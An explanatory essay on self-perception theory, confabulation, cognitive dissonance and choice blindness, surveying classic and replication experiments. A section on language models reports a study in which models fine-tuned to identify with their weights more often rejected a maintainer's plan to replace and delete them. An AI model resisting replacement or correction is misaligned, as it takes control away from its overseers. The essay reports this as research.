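# Self-perception theory and whether invented accounts of oneself guide later action

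## Where an account of oneself comes from and what it does

In 1967, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory, the idea that people often infer their own attitudes from what they have done, much as an onlooker would. These inferences can be wrong, and people can sincerely give reasons for their actions that had nothing to do with them. Psychologists and philosophers have therefore asked whether a mistaken account of oneself affects what the person later wants and does. Researchers have recently begun to ask the same about language models, the programs behind chatbots.

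An experiment at Lund University in Sweden raises the question of whether people's invented explanations for their choices affect what they choose later. A woman looks at photographs of two faces for four seconds and points to the one she finds more attractive. The experimenter uses a card trick to hand her the other photograph, and she does not notice. When asked why she preferred this face, she names something she likes about it. Later she sees the same two faces again, without the trick, and picks the one she had first turned down.

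Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, ran this procedure with forty people, each of whom saw fifteen pairs of faces, three of them swapped. Participants detected about a third of the swaps, counting those where they said only afterwards that something had seemed strange. When they chose again, they picked their original face 93.3% of the time for unswapped pairs, 56.6% for swapped pairs, and 43.8% for pairs whose swap they had missed. After a missed swap, then, they picked the face they had first rejected more often than not. The reasons they gave may not have caused this change, because participants also came to believe that they had chosen that face. Johansson and colleagues concede that their design cannot separate the effect of the belief from that of the explaining.

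The reason cannot have caused the original choice, whatever it did later, because it explains a choice the person did not make. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), which reports the group's first experiment of this kind, illustrates this with someone who picks a blond woman and then gives dark hair as the reason. In Live Science's *Duped and Clueless*, a man from that experiment says of a face he had turned down, "She's radiant," and adds, "I like earrings!" Nobody knows which face he would have picked next, because only the later experiment had a second round.

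### Confabulation and its neighbours

The remark about earrings is a small piece of a self-narrative, which is any account a person or system gives of what it is like and why it acts as it does. A self-narrative can be as long as a life story or as short as three words. Much of it concerns attitudes. An attitude is a leaning for or against something, such as liking a face or opposing a tax. Psychologists usually measure attitudes by asking people for a rating or watching what they choose.

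The man was also confabulating. Confabulation is a sincere explanation or memory report that is not based on what really happened. In medicine, the word describes a symptom of brain damage and dementia. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti introduces this clinical sense with the case of Henry, whose memory suffered after damage to the frontal part of his brain (Bortolotti, 2017, *Stranger than Fiction*). Henry has been married for thirty years and has four children, but he says that he has been married for four months. Asked how he can have four children after four months, he says, falsely, that they are adopted. Henry has no reliable memory to consult, so he says what seems likely to him given the little he still knows.

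*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, a philosophical paper on memory, lists a clinical kind called behaviorally spontaneous confabulation, whose hallmark is that patients act on what they have made up. This shows that a false account can guide conduct. But these patients also have amnesia and do not know where they are or what day it is, so their behavior is weak evidence of how invented reasons affect healthy people.

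In the everyday sense, confabulation does not require brain damage. According to Bortolotti, people confabulate when they do not know some of the main causes of their choice and give an explanation that is not grounded in evidence about those causes. They do not say "I don't know" because they are unaware of their ignorance. Most confabulated explanations are wrong, but someone who hits on the right one by luck has still confabulated.

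Several other things look like confabulation from outside. Bortolotti separates some of them with imaginary shoppers, whom she borrows from a survey in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had people choose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. All her shoppers take the pair on the far right, and all say that they took it because it was the brightest:

- Roberto took it because of where it lay, has no idea of this, and sincerely cites the brightness. He confabulates.
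- Sylvia really did see that pair as brighter and took it for that reason. She has made a simple error about the stockings, while her account of herself is correct.
- Swati hears "why?" as a request for a good reason and finds one after the fact. This comes close to what people ordinarily call rationalization, where the speaker is defending the choice and is not trying to trace its cause.

Another shopper would be lying if he knew he had grabbed the nearest pair but talked about brightness to seem discerning.

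Real cases are less clear-cut than that of the shoppers. Bortolotti also describes a company director who hires Tim over Arya and says he has more experience, though the two have the same amount. If the director has never heard of implicit bias, she resembles Roberto. If she has attended a workshop on it but refuses to apply it to herself because she thinks of herself as fair, she has a motive for her explanation, and it becomes hard to say where confabulation stops and rationalization begins.

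False memory also overlaps with confabulation. A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or happened differently, and it may come from someone else. Henry's account of his adopted children is both a confabulation and a false memory, but Roberto's account of his stockings is not a false memory, since he remembers which pair he took. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that they had fallen ill after eating egg salad as children. A significant minority came to believe it, although they had at first denied it. An invented answer can also become a false memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, an experiment that altered people's answers to a questionnaire, participants who had missed an alteration later misremembered their answer in the altered direction 68% of the time. For unaltered statements,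 they reported a different answer 19% of the time.

### Origin, effect and later truth

"I like earrings" invites three different questions, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One question, about origin, is whether earrings led the man to point at a photograph. The answer depends on what influenced him at the time, not on what the photograph shows. Bortolotti describes another shopper, Freya, who takes a nightgown because it lies on her right but says she took it because it is softer. The nightgown is softer, but that is not why she took it.

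Another question is whether the account has any effect. Would the man have chosen differently afterwards if he had never come to believe that he likes earrings? If not, the belief is epiphenomenal, meaning that some process produced it but it has no effect on what happens next. Similarly, a speedometer needle closely tracks a car's speed, but bending the needle will not slow the car down. An account can therefore match later conduct without causing any of it. Someone who says "I take an umbrella because I hate getting wet" will no doubt take one the next time it rains, but she would have done so even if she had never put her reason into words. To show an effect, an experimenter has to change the account and keep everything else the same.

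An account has later truth if it becomes true because someone believes it. No later event can make it true that earrings drew the man to the first photograph. But "I like earrings" is also a claim about his taste in general, and he could come to like earrings because he believes he does. A belief can also affect what someone does without becoming true. A man who thinks he is a careful driver may take corners faster as a result, which makes his belief less true.

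The difference between these questions comes up when Bortolotti answers philosophers who treat confabulation as a failure of self-knowledge. One of their reasons is that what people say about their own minds predicts their later behaviour poorly. Bortolotti points out that we do not know whether shoppers who cite the texture of their stockings would pick the softest pair at the next survey. If they did not, she thinks this would show that their taste in stockings had not settled, and would be only weak evidence that they did not know what they chose.

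People can accept a false account of their own views, and their later views can shift towards it. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people to rate political proposals on a tablet, which then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. A few minutes later, attitudes across all altered answers, including those people had corrected, had moved 12.8 mm towards the false answer on a 100 mm scale, compared with unaltered answers. About 4.6 mm of that shift remained after a week. The shift is modest, but the average includes many people who were never fooled. For 41% of the false answers that people had accepted, their opinion a week later was on the opposite side of the midline from their original answer, compared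 with 12% for unaltered answers.

The same paper reports an earlier study by Taya and colleagues (2014), in which preferences for faces shifted at first but showed no effect a week later. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how sympathetic various faces looked, then showed them their ratings with some changed by three points out of ten. The participants missed nearly 41% of the changes. After a short interval, the experimenters told them that some ratings had been changed and asked for the originals. Participants gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials. The effect of the false ratings seems not to have lasted, although the experimenters had warned participants about the changes and asked them to recall their earlier ratings, not to rate the faces again.

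With two everyday examples for the true accounts, all four combinations occur:

| | Changes what comes later | Leaves it as it would have been |
|---|---|---|
| True of the past | A woman gave up smoking for her daughter's sake, says so, and years later refuses a cigarette because she remembers it | A man took an umbrella because of the rain, says so, and would take one next time even if he had never said it |
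| False of the past | People accept an altered answer about a political proposal, and a week later their opinion still leans that way | People accept a swapped face as their choice, and a week later their preferences show no trace of it |

We cannot tell whether a person's stated reason will affect what that person does later from knowing whether it was invented or accurate.

### Why researchers ask this about language models

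A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. It adds a piece and repeats the calculation on the lengthened text until it has a full reply. The calculation uses a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set these by training, which adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions on enormous amounts of text. They then train the model further to reply as a helpful assistant. The context window is the text the model can use to produce its next output, usually including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. This text influences the next reply without changing the weights, so its influence ends once the text is gone. Fine-tuning is further training that does change the weights, and its effects outlast the conversation.

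A self-description can therefore reach a model in two ways. A user can write "you are an agreeable person" into the context window, or a developer can fine-tune the model on sentences about what it is. A description in the context window almost certainly has some effect, because everything there goes into the model's calculation, but it may or may not make the model act as described.

Language models describe themselves fluently. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), researchers gave 25 models a personality questionnaire written for language models. The models' self-descriptions differed, though a few were almost identical and every model denied being deferential. People who rated the models' behaviour rarely agreed with these self-descriptions. Across the nine models the researchers compared closely, self-descriptions and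 human ratings were unrelated or negatively correlated on every trait except wordiness.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared the traits that twelve models reported with how the models did on tasks that psychologists use to measure risk-taking, bias, honesty and conformity. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction known from studies of people, where guessing would give 50%. When the team wrote an agreeable character into the context window, the models rated themselves as much more agreeable but gave in to a user's contrary opinion about as often as before. This is decent evidence that a model's self-description can have little bearing on its behavior. However, the human pattern may be the wrong standard for a program. The largest Qwen model also matched that pattern 82%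 of the time, so the result may not carry over to the bigger models released since.

Fine-tuning gives a different result. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to, making a separate version for each of several answers, such as the model's weights or the goal it pursues. They filtered out anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value. In a scenario where a maintainer proposed to replace the weights and delete every copy of the old ones, models that had learned "I am my weights" rejected the proposal 45 percentage points more often than they had before training. Models that had learned to identify with their goal rejected a proposal to replace the goal only 8 points more often. The models were choosing options from a list in written scenarios, which a sceptic could fairly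 call one more self-report.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour. It concludes that a tuned model's predictions have to be checked against what the model does after the training, because a good match with its old behaviour overstates its self-knowledge.

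## Self-perception theory and its rival, cognitive dissonance

Bem's theory explains how someone could arrive at a mistaken account of himself without lying and with his memory intact. Bem published a first version in 1965, used the theory in 1967 to reinterpret a well-known set of experiments, and restated it at length in 1972. The theory makes two claims. The first is that people learn about their own attitudes and emotions partly by inferring them from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. EBSCO's reference article *Self-perception theory (SPT)* gives this as the theory's first postulate. The second is that when the inner signs of an attitude are weak or ambiguous, a person has to rely on the same evidence as an outside observer.

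The word "partly" matters because people know some of their internal states without observing their own behavior. Someone with a toothache doesn't need to notice herself wincing to know that she has it. But if a friend asks whether she likes the radio station in her kitchen, she may find no strong feeling either way and answer that she must like it, since she has it on every morning. Her flatmate could have reached the same conclusion from the same habit.

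Circumstances come into it because they can explain the behaviour in another way. If the dial on the radio has been stuck for a year, neither the woman nor her flatmate can conclude much about her taste. Psychologists call this discounting: people give an attitude less credit for a behaviour when an outside cause would explain it. (Discounting also implies that a reward for doing something enjoyable may lead people to conclude that they enjoy it less, an effect known as overjustification.)

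A small calculation makes the logic exact. It is a reconstruction with invented numbers, not Bem's own mathematics. Suppose a man tells a stranger that a task was fun, and an observer wants to know whether he really liked it. Before hearing him, the observer puts the chance at 0.5. Someone has paid the man a small sum to praise the task. The observer thinks that for so little money he would do it with probability 0.8 if he liked the task and only 0.2 if he did not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that he liked it:

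(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

For a large sum, almost anyone would praise the task, with probability 0.95 if he liked it and 0.90 if he did not:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475 ÷ 0.925 ≈ 0.51

The man says the same thing in both cases. If he was paid little, his praise is good evidence that he liked the task, because a man who disliked it would seldom praise it for so little money. Praise he was well paid to give barely changes the observer's opinion.

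According to Bem, the man may reason about himself in the same way. In this reconstruction, his starting figure includes whatever he can feel directly. If he clearly remembers being bored and starts at 0.05, having praised the task for little pay raises his estimate to only about 0.17, and he still concludes that he disliked it. Self-perception should therefore matter most where people don't already have a firm attitude.

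### The one-dollar experiment

The experiments that Bem reinterpreted were based on Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict, and the theory holds that this discomfort pushes people to change one of them. For example, a man who found a task dull but has just told someone it was fun has two conflicting thoughts. Since he cannot take back what he said, he can ease the discomfort by coming to think better of the task.

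Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, expressed this as a ratio. Let D be the sum of the thoughts that clash with what the man said and C the sum of those that fit it, such as the knowledge that someone paid him to say it. The total dissonance depends on D ÷ (D + C). To use invented numbers again, if D is 4, a small payment that makes C equal to 1 gives a ratio of 0.8, and a large payment that makes C equal to 12 lowers it to 0.25. The theory predicts that a person changes his opinion most when the payment is only just enough to get him to speak. This was surprising in the 1950s, when it seemed natural to expect that a bigger reward would produce a bigger change.

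To test it, Festinger and Carlsmith recruited 71 male students at Stanford University. Each student spent half an hour using one hand to fill a tray with spools, empty it and fill it again, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told him, falsely, that the study was about how people perform when they have heard good things about the tasks in advance. Acting embarrassed, he explained that the person who usually praised the tasks was unavailable. He asked the student to fill in this once and to be on call in case it happened again, offering some students one dollar and others twenty. The student then went into the next room and told a young woman, who was secretly working for the experimenters, that the tasks were interesting and fun. When she objected that a friend had found them boring, most students assured her that she would enjoy them.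 Students in a control group did the same tasks but were not asked to praise them.

Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group a student was in asked him about the experiment, supposedly for a survey by the psychology department. The interviewer asked for several ratings, of which two ran from −5 to +5:

| Group (20 students each) | How enjoyable the tasks were | Wish to take part in a similar experiment |
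|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| One dollar | +1.35 | +1.20 |
| Twenty dollars | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The one-dollar group's enjoyment ratings differed significantly from those of both other groups. The second question, about what the students would be willing to do again, is closer to later conduct. The averages follow the same order, but the answers varied so much that a difference as large as the one between the two paid groups would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

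Festinger and Carlsmith also considered whether the one-dollar students had tried harder and convinced themselves in the process. They had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know how much each student was paid scored the recordings. If anything, the twenty-dollar students had praised the tasks slightly more and slightly more convincingly.

The experiment is weakened by its exclusions. Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the data of eleven students, seven from the one-dollar group and four from the twenty-dollar group. Some had guessed the purpose of the payment. But two of the one-dollar students had told the woman that the tasks were boring and that they had been hired to say otherwise, and a third had demanded her phone number so that he could explain things later. These three may well have disliked the tasks and not wanted to pretend. If so, removing them would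 raise the average of the one-dollar group, which was the group supposed to show the change.

### What observers made of it

Bem explains the same ratings without assuming any discomfort. A student hears himself praise the tasks and asks, in effect, why he did so. Twenty dollars is enough to explain the praise but one dollar is not, so a student paid one dollar infers that he must have found the tasks fairly enjoyable. This fits the ratings of the twenty-dollar group, which were about the same as the control group's. Similarly, the well-paid praise in the calculation left the observer's estimate almost unchanged.

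To support this, Bem ran what he called interpersonal simulations. He had people listen to a recording of a man enthusiastically describing the peg-turning task, and told some of them that the man had been paid one dollar to say this and others that he had been paid twenty. The listeners had no access to the man's feelings and no uncomfortable conflict of their own to resolve, yet those who thought he had been paid one dollar judged that he had enjoyed the task more. Bem argued that if outsiders can reproduce the pattern from a description, the students may have arrived at their ratings in the same way, by judging their own behavior as an outsider would.

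The simulation shows that inference from behaviour and payment is enough to produce the pattern, but not that the students made that inference, because different processes can lead to the same ratings. The match also depends on what the observers attend to. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who focused on the person explained his behaviour by his own motivation, while observers who focused on the situation explained it by outside causes. Bem's listeners heard a man speak for some time but were given only one fact about money, which may have drawn their attention to the man.

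Whichever theory is right, the students' behaviour shows that the inference would have been poor. Only three of the 51 students whom the experimenter tried to hire refused. Students who had been bored must have agreed about as readily as students who had not, even for a dollar, because it is hard to turn down an embarrassed experimenter who needs a favour. The probability that someone who disliked the task would praise it for a dollar was therefore far above the 0.2 used in the calculation. A student who concluded "I said it for a dollar, so I must have liked it" had overlooked the pressure on him and invented a reason for his own conduct.

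The dispute between the two theories therefore bears on whether an invented account can affect what comes later. On Bem's theory, the student's mistaken explanation of his behaviour produces his new attitude to the task, whereas on Festinger's the discomfort produces it, and any explanation the student gives of himself might have no effect on it.

### Attempts to separate the theories

The dollar experiment could not distinguish between the two theories, because both predict that a small payment changes attitudes more than a large one. Payment also had inconsistent effects. Schlenker, Forsyth and colleagues (1980) list several experiments in which a larger payment produced more attitude change in some conditions and less in others. Psychologists instead varied participants' freedom to refuse, telling some that taking part was entirely up to them and instructing the rest to go ahead. According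 to FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an educational text on the theory, researchers came to regard choice, responsibility and harmful consequences as critical for producing attitude change.

Psychologists now call the procedure induced compliance, a milder name than its earlier one. An experimenter gets people to argue or act against an attitude they hold, then measures that attitude. The usual task is to write a short essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. This task is so standard that researchers have given a version of it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model.

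Varying whether people chose to write such an essay did not separate the theories any better than varying the money had. Dissonance theory predicts that people who write one freely will feel more discomfort and change their attitudes more, because they have no excuse for writing it. Bem's theory predicts that they will infer more strongly that they agree with the essay, because they see no outside cause for writing it. Some psychologists concluded that no experiment could decide between the two theories, since each could explain the results that supporters of the other cited.

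The theories differ over whether the person has to feel anything. In an early experiment, Waterman looked for signs of arousal, a state of bodily and mental tension. He had 77 male first-year students write an essay, some of them against their own position, and then gave them an easy task and a difficult one. Arousal tends to improve performance on easy tasks and harm it on difficult ones, and the students who had argued against their own position showed both effects. This suggests that arguing against one's own position is stressful, but it doesn't show whether the stress changes anyone's mind.

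Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested that in 1974 by giving everyone in their main groups a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient, and then having them write an essay against their own views. Some participants had a lot of choice about whether to write the essay, and others had little. Zanna and Cooper told some participants that the pill would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and others that it would do nothing. Participants with little choice did not change their attitudes, whatever they believed about the pill. Among those with a lot of choice, the ones who expected to feel tense did not change either, while the ones who expected to feel relaxed changed the most.

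Dissonance theory easily explains this result. A person who feels uneasy while writing and has just taken a pill that supposedly causes tension will blame the pill, and has no reason to revise his opinion. If he feels uneasy despite a pill that supposedly calms him, he will conclude that something is really bothering him. Bem's theory has trouble explaining the result because the essay, the instructions and the freedom to refuse were the same in all the high-choice groups. An observer who knew only those facts would have drawn the same conclusion about every writer in those groups.

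Even if people do change their minds to relieve discomfort, they may sometimes do so by inference instead. In 1977, Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed that each theory is right about different cases. They assumed that a person's attitude covers a range of positions. Someone who thinks fees should stay as they are may find a small rise tolerable and a doubling outrageous. Their experiment was designed much like the pill experiment, but varied whether the writer could accept the position the essay defended. The results favoured self-perception when the position was acceptable to the writer and dissonance when he rejected it.

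This division fits both theories. Someone who writes for a position close to his own has nothing to feel bad about, but he may learn from the essay that he leans a little further that way than he had thought. If he detests the position, he already knows what he thinks, so he has little to infer from the essay but good reason to feel uncomfortable about writing it.

An experiment on environmental attitudes by Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin (1981) supports the self-perception side of this division, without requiring participants to argue for a position. They first separated participants who had well-defined attitudes to being an environmentalist from those who did not. One version of a questionnaire then reminded participants of things they had done for the environment, by asking, for example, whether they had ever recycled. The other reminded them of their lapses, by asking whether they always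 recycled. Participants with poorly defined attitudes rated themselves as much more pro-environment after the first version than after the second, while the questions had little effect on those with well-defined attitudes. All the participants had presumably recycled on some occasions and not on others, so how those with poorly defined attitudes saw themselves depended on which occasions they were thinking about.

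Both theories still had critics. Sivacek, in a thesis on Bem's theory, credits it with immense influence on social psychology but calls it internally inconsistent and says a great deal of evidence contradicts its main tenets. Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, pointed out that recent versions of dissonance theory had replaced the need for consistent thoughts with a need to protect self-esteem, and no longer covered some of Festinger's own examples. They suggested that it might by then be a different theory.

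The experiments were also very small. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), a survey of the field, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues report that Zanna and Cooper's experiment averaged ten people per group and that of Fazio, Zanna and Cooper averaged eight. Across 104 studies from more than fifty years in which participants wrote essays against their own views, the median was 13.5 people per group. A study comparing two groups needs about 86 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology, and the largest of the earlier studies averaged 70. Experiments this small can detect a real effect only if it is very large or by luck. When journals then publish mainly the successes, the published record exaggerates the effect and may include one that does not exist. None of the earlier studies' analyses had been registered in advance, which would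 have made it harder to search for a favourable result. The pill experiment and the division of territory therefore rest on less evidence than their place in the history of the subject suggests.

### The replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, set out to test the procedure on a large enough scale to settle whether it works. They modelled their study on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, in which thirty students wrote about a ban on alcohol at their university. Croyle and Cooper reported a Cohen's d of 2.40, compared with a typical value of about 0.4 in social psychology. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers.

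For the new study, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, of whom 3,822 were included in the main comparison. Most of the others were excluded because they had guessed the study's purpose or would not be at the same university the following year. In almost all laboratories the topic was a rise in tuition fees. Most students rated their agreement with the rise at least a week beforehand, and they were strongly against it, with an average of about 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 9.

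In the laboratory, the students read that a university committee was considering the rise and wanted arguments on both sides. They then went into one of three groups:

- **High choice, opposing essay.** The experimenter reminded the students that taking part was completely voluntary and asked whether they were willing. They signed a form to confirm it, and then wrote arguments in favour of the rise.
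- **Low choice, opposing essay.** The experimenter told the students to begin, and they wrote the same kind of arguments.
- **High choice, neutral essay.** The students received the same reminder and form, but wrote about other topics that future committees should look into.

Writing took three to five minutes, and the students then rated the fee rise again. Vaidis and colleagues included in their main analysis students who had refused to write or had argued against the rise. Earlier researchers had usually removed such people, who tend to have the firmest opinions. Removing them can make it look as if opinions changed when they did not.

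| | High choice, opposing essay | Low choice, opposing essay | High choice, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy after the essay (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the first rating | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

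Students who argued for the policy became less hostile to it than those who wrote the neutral essay, by about half a point on the nine-point scale (d = 0.26), though they were still firmly against it. Whether they had felt free to refuse made no difference. The estimated effect of choice was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04, which excludes even the modest effect of 0.20 that Vaidis and colleagues had assumed in planning the study. The result was the same when they used a longer set of attitude questions and when they removed students who had not followed the instructions. It did not differ significantly between laboratories.

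This is a serious failure for dissonance theory. Choice had been the main way of producing dissonance since the late 1960s, and many versions of the theory treat it as essential. Vaidis and colleagues suggest that the results might still fit versions that give inconsistency the central role, since both groups who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and conflict than the neutral group. But the results do not fully fit Festinger's original theory. The ratio he and Carlsmith used counts outside pressure among the thoughts that reduce dissonance, so students who had simply received an order should still have changed less than those given a choice. Also, among the students with high choice who had argued for the policy, those who felt more uncomfortable ended up less favourable to it, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

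Bem's theory does no better at predicting the effect of choice. An experimenter's instruction is an outside cause, which should lead a student to discount his essay as evidence of what he thinks. Students who were told to write should therefore have learned less about themselves than students who agreed to. A separate objection, from Vaidis and colleagues, is that a self-perception account cannot account for the discomfort students reported. This objection is weaker, because people can feel uncomfortable while writing and still infer their attitude, and nothing in the data shows that the discomfort caused the change.

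A defender of Bem has a better reply, based on the division proposed in 1977. Students who rate a policy at 1.6 out of 9 know that they dislike it, and self-perception theory was never meant to explain much in cases like that. The replication therefore tested a case where dissonance theory should be strongest and self-perception theory weak. It leaves open whether discounting affects people who have no firm opinion, like Chaiken and Baldwin's participants. But if this reply is right, self-perception theory cannot easily explain why arguing for the rise changed the students' attitudes at all.

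The result also suggests that self-explanations did not cause the change in attitude. Giving people a choice, or paying them very little, is meant to change how they explain their own behaviour, from "they told me to" or "I did it for the money" to "I did it because I wanted to". If such explanations were behind the attitude change, altering them should have altered the change, but in the replication it did not. The half-point shift more likely came from something both groups shared, such as having spent several minutes thinking of good reasons for higher fees, which would make it a case of self-persuasion.

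### Did low choice feel low?

One way to defend the choice effect is to argue that the replication never created a proper low-choice group, as Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones did in a commentary. Sleegers and colleagues, who include the leaders of the replication, replied to it. The students who were simply told to write rated their freedom to decline at 4.44, close to the middle of the scale. If they felt moderately free, they may also have experienced dissonance and changed their attitudes for the same reason as the high-choice group.

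Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data using how free each student reported feeling instead of which instructions the student had received. Among students who had argued for the policy, only those who felt highly free had brought their attitudes into line with their essays. Pauer and colleagues take this as support for the original theory. They also suggest why the instructions might have stopped working. As Sleegers and colleagues summarise it, people now sign consent forms that stress their freedom and click through choices all day, if only about website cookies, so they may assume they can refuse unless told otherwise.

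Sleegers and colleagues compared the low-choice group's ratings of felt freedom with those in 61 earlier studies, and accept that they were high. But nine of those studies reported even higher ratings for low choice, and their researchers still interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory. Earlier support for the theory evidently did not depend on low-choice participants feeling that they had no choice.

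They reply that the reanalysis shows a correlation between two things the students reported, which other differences between students could produce. A student passionately against higher fees may feel he had less freedom in writing the essay, and he is also less likely to change his mind. Felt freedom and attitude change would then be correlated even if neither caused the other. Also, among students who wrote the neutral essay, those who felt freer became less favourable to the policy, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

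The two defences are also hard to combine. The instructions changed how free the students felt by about two points out of nine. If attitude change rises steadily with felt freedom, as Sleegers and colleagues say the reanalysis assumes, that gap should have produced at least some difference in attitude change between the groups. If attitude change instead depends on felt freedom passing a threshold, and the low-choice students had already passed it, the lack of a difference makes sense, but this contradicts the steady relationship in the reanalysis. Sleegers and colleagues note that dissonance theorists disagree about which view is right.

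Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that working on an unrelated task first could have made the essay seem less important to the students, and that the essays may have been too long. Many sessions took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and students may have blamed their unease on masks and precautions, much as Zanna and Cooper's participants had blamed a pill. Sleegers and colleagues reply that if a short task beforehand were enough to remove the effect, dissonance would hardly ever occur in daily life, where people are always in the middle of something. They also point out that arguing for the policy did change attitudes, which should not have happened if the pandemic had kept attitudes from changing.

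The objection about low choice is the most serious of these because the ratings support its premise, but nobody has yet shown that it explains the result. Sleegers and colleagues claim to have shown that one of dissonance theory's main procedures is unreliable, not that the theory is wrong. They suggest that researchers may need experiments with more than two levels of choice to work out how choice relates to attitude change.

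## How experiments show that people invent reasons

If a man says he bought his car for its safety record, his friends may suspect that he liked the colour, but neither they nor he can check what made him choose it. Nobody can easily prove him wrong, so people usually take his word for it. To show that he invented his reason, an experimenter would have to know what caused the choice, or at least that the stated reason cannot have caused it.

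### Influences that people overlook

Bortolotti based her imaginary shoppers on a stocking survey by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices and judgements. When people have to give a reason, they rely on common assumptions about what causes what, or choose a cause that seems plausible. On this view, they explain themselves much as Bem's observer would explain them.

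*Choice Blindness*, a doctoral thesis from Lund (Johansson, 2006), describes Nisbett and Wilson's survey in a shopping centre, where people chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and they talked instead about the quality or texture of the fabric. Nisbett and Wilson did not know why position mattered, but guessed that people may have looked along the row from left to right and put off judging until they reached the end.

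The survey shows that position swayed the shoppers as a group, but not which of them it swayed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 shoppers chose the rightmost pair, when about 25 would have done so without any effect of position. Position then swayed at least 15 or so, but we can't tell which ones. The rightmost pair may also have really felt softer to some shoppers, who would then, like Bortolotti's Sylvia, be right about why they chose it.

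Nisbett and Wilson also cited other researchers' work, including a 1969 experiment by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues. Students on an outdoor survival course had to eat grasshoppers. Some had a friendly instructor, and others had a hostile one who yelled at his assistants and laughed at the students. The students with the hostile instructor liked the taste more, as dissonance theory predicts, since they could not explain eating the grasshoppers by how much they liked him. Johansson says that these students would not have known that the instructor had influenced their opinion, which is likely. But someone can overlook an influence without inventing a reason, and the ratings alone do not show what reasons the students would have given.

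To test their view more generally, Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with guesses by outsiders who had read only a description of the situation. If the people themselves were no more accurate than the outsiders, they presumably had no special information. Psychologists spent about a decade on this comparison and made no progress. Like Bem's simulations, it could not show how people had arrived at their answers.

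### A patient with a divided brain

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux could be much surer of the cause with one patient, a teenager known as P.S., whom they studied in the 1970s. Surgeons had treated his epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of his brain. When someone looks straight ahead, each half of the brain receives what they see on the opposite side. Each half also mainly controls the hand on the opposite side, and in most people the left half produces speech. After the operation, the two halves can no longer directly share what they receive.

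P.S. fixed his eyes on a point while the experimenters flashed a picture of a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, too briefly for him to look from one to the other. He then had to point to cards that went with what he had seen, and he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow. But when the experimenters asked why he had chosen these cards, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

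The half of his brain that produced this answer had seen the picture of the claw but not the picture of the snow. P.S. could see his left hand pointing to a shovel, and he gave a reason that fitted both the shovel and the claw. Here, unlike in the stocking survey, we can match one false reason to one choice, and the experimenters had supplied the cause of that choice themselves.

This split-brain case is much weaker evidence about people whose brains are intact. The surgeons had cut the connection that normally carries the missing information, and years of severe epilepsy may have changed how the patient's brain worked before the operation. Few people have had this surgery. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) add in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that neurological patients often say things so far from reality that a listener can tell they are implausible.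 Healthy people's invented reasons, if they exist, would sound sensible, so an experimenter would need another way to detect them.

### Swapped faces

The 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, in which a man praised the earrings of a woman whose face he had not chosen, was designed to detect invented reasons. It relies on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice when a choice or answer presented as their own is not the one they gave. The experimenters need to know only which face someone preferred, not why. They then ask about the other face as if the person had chosen it.

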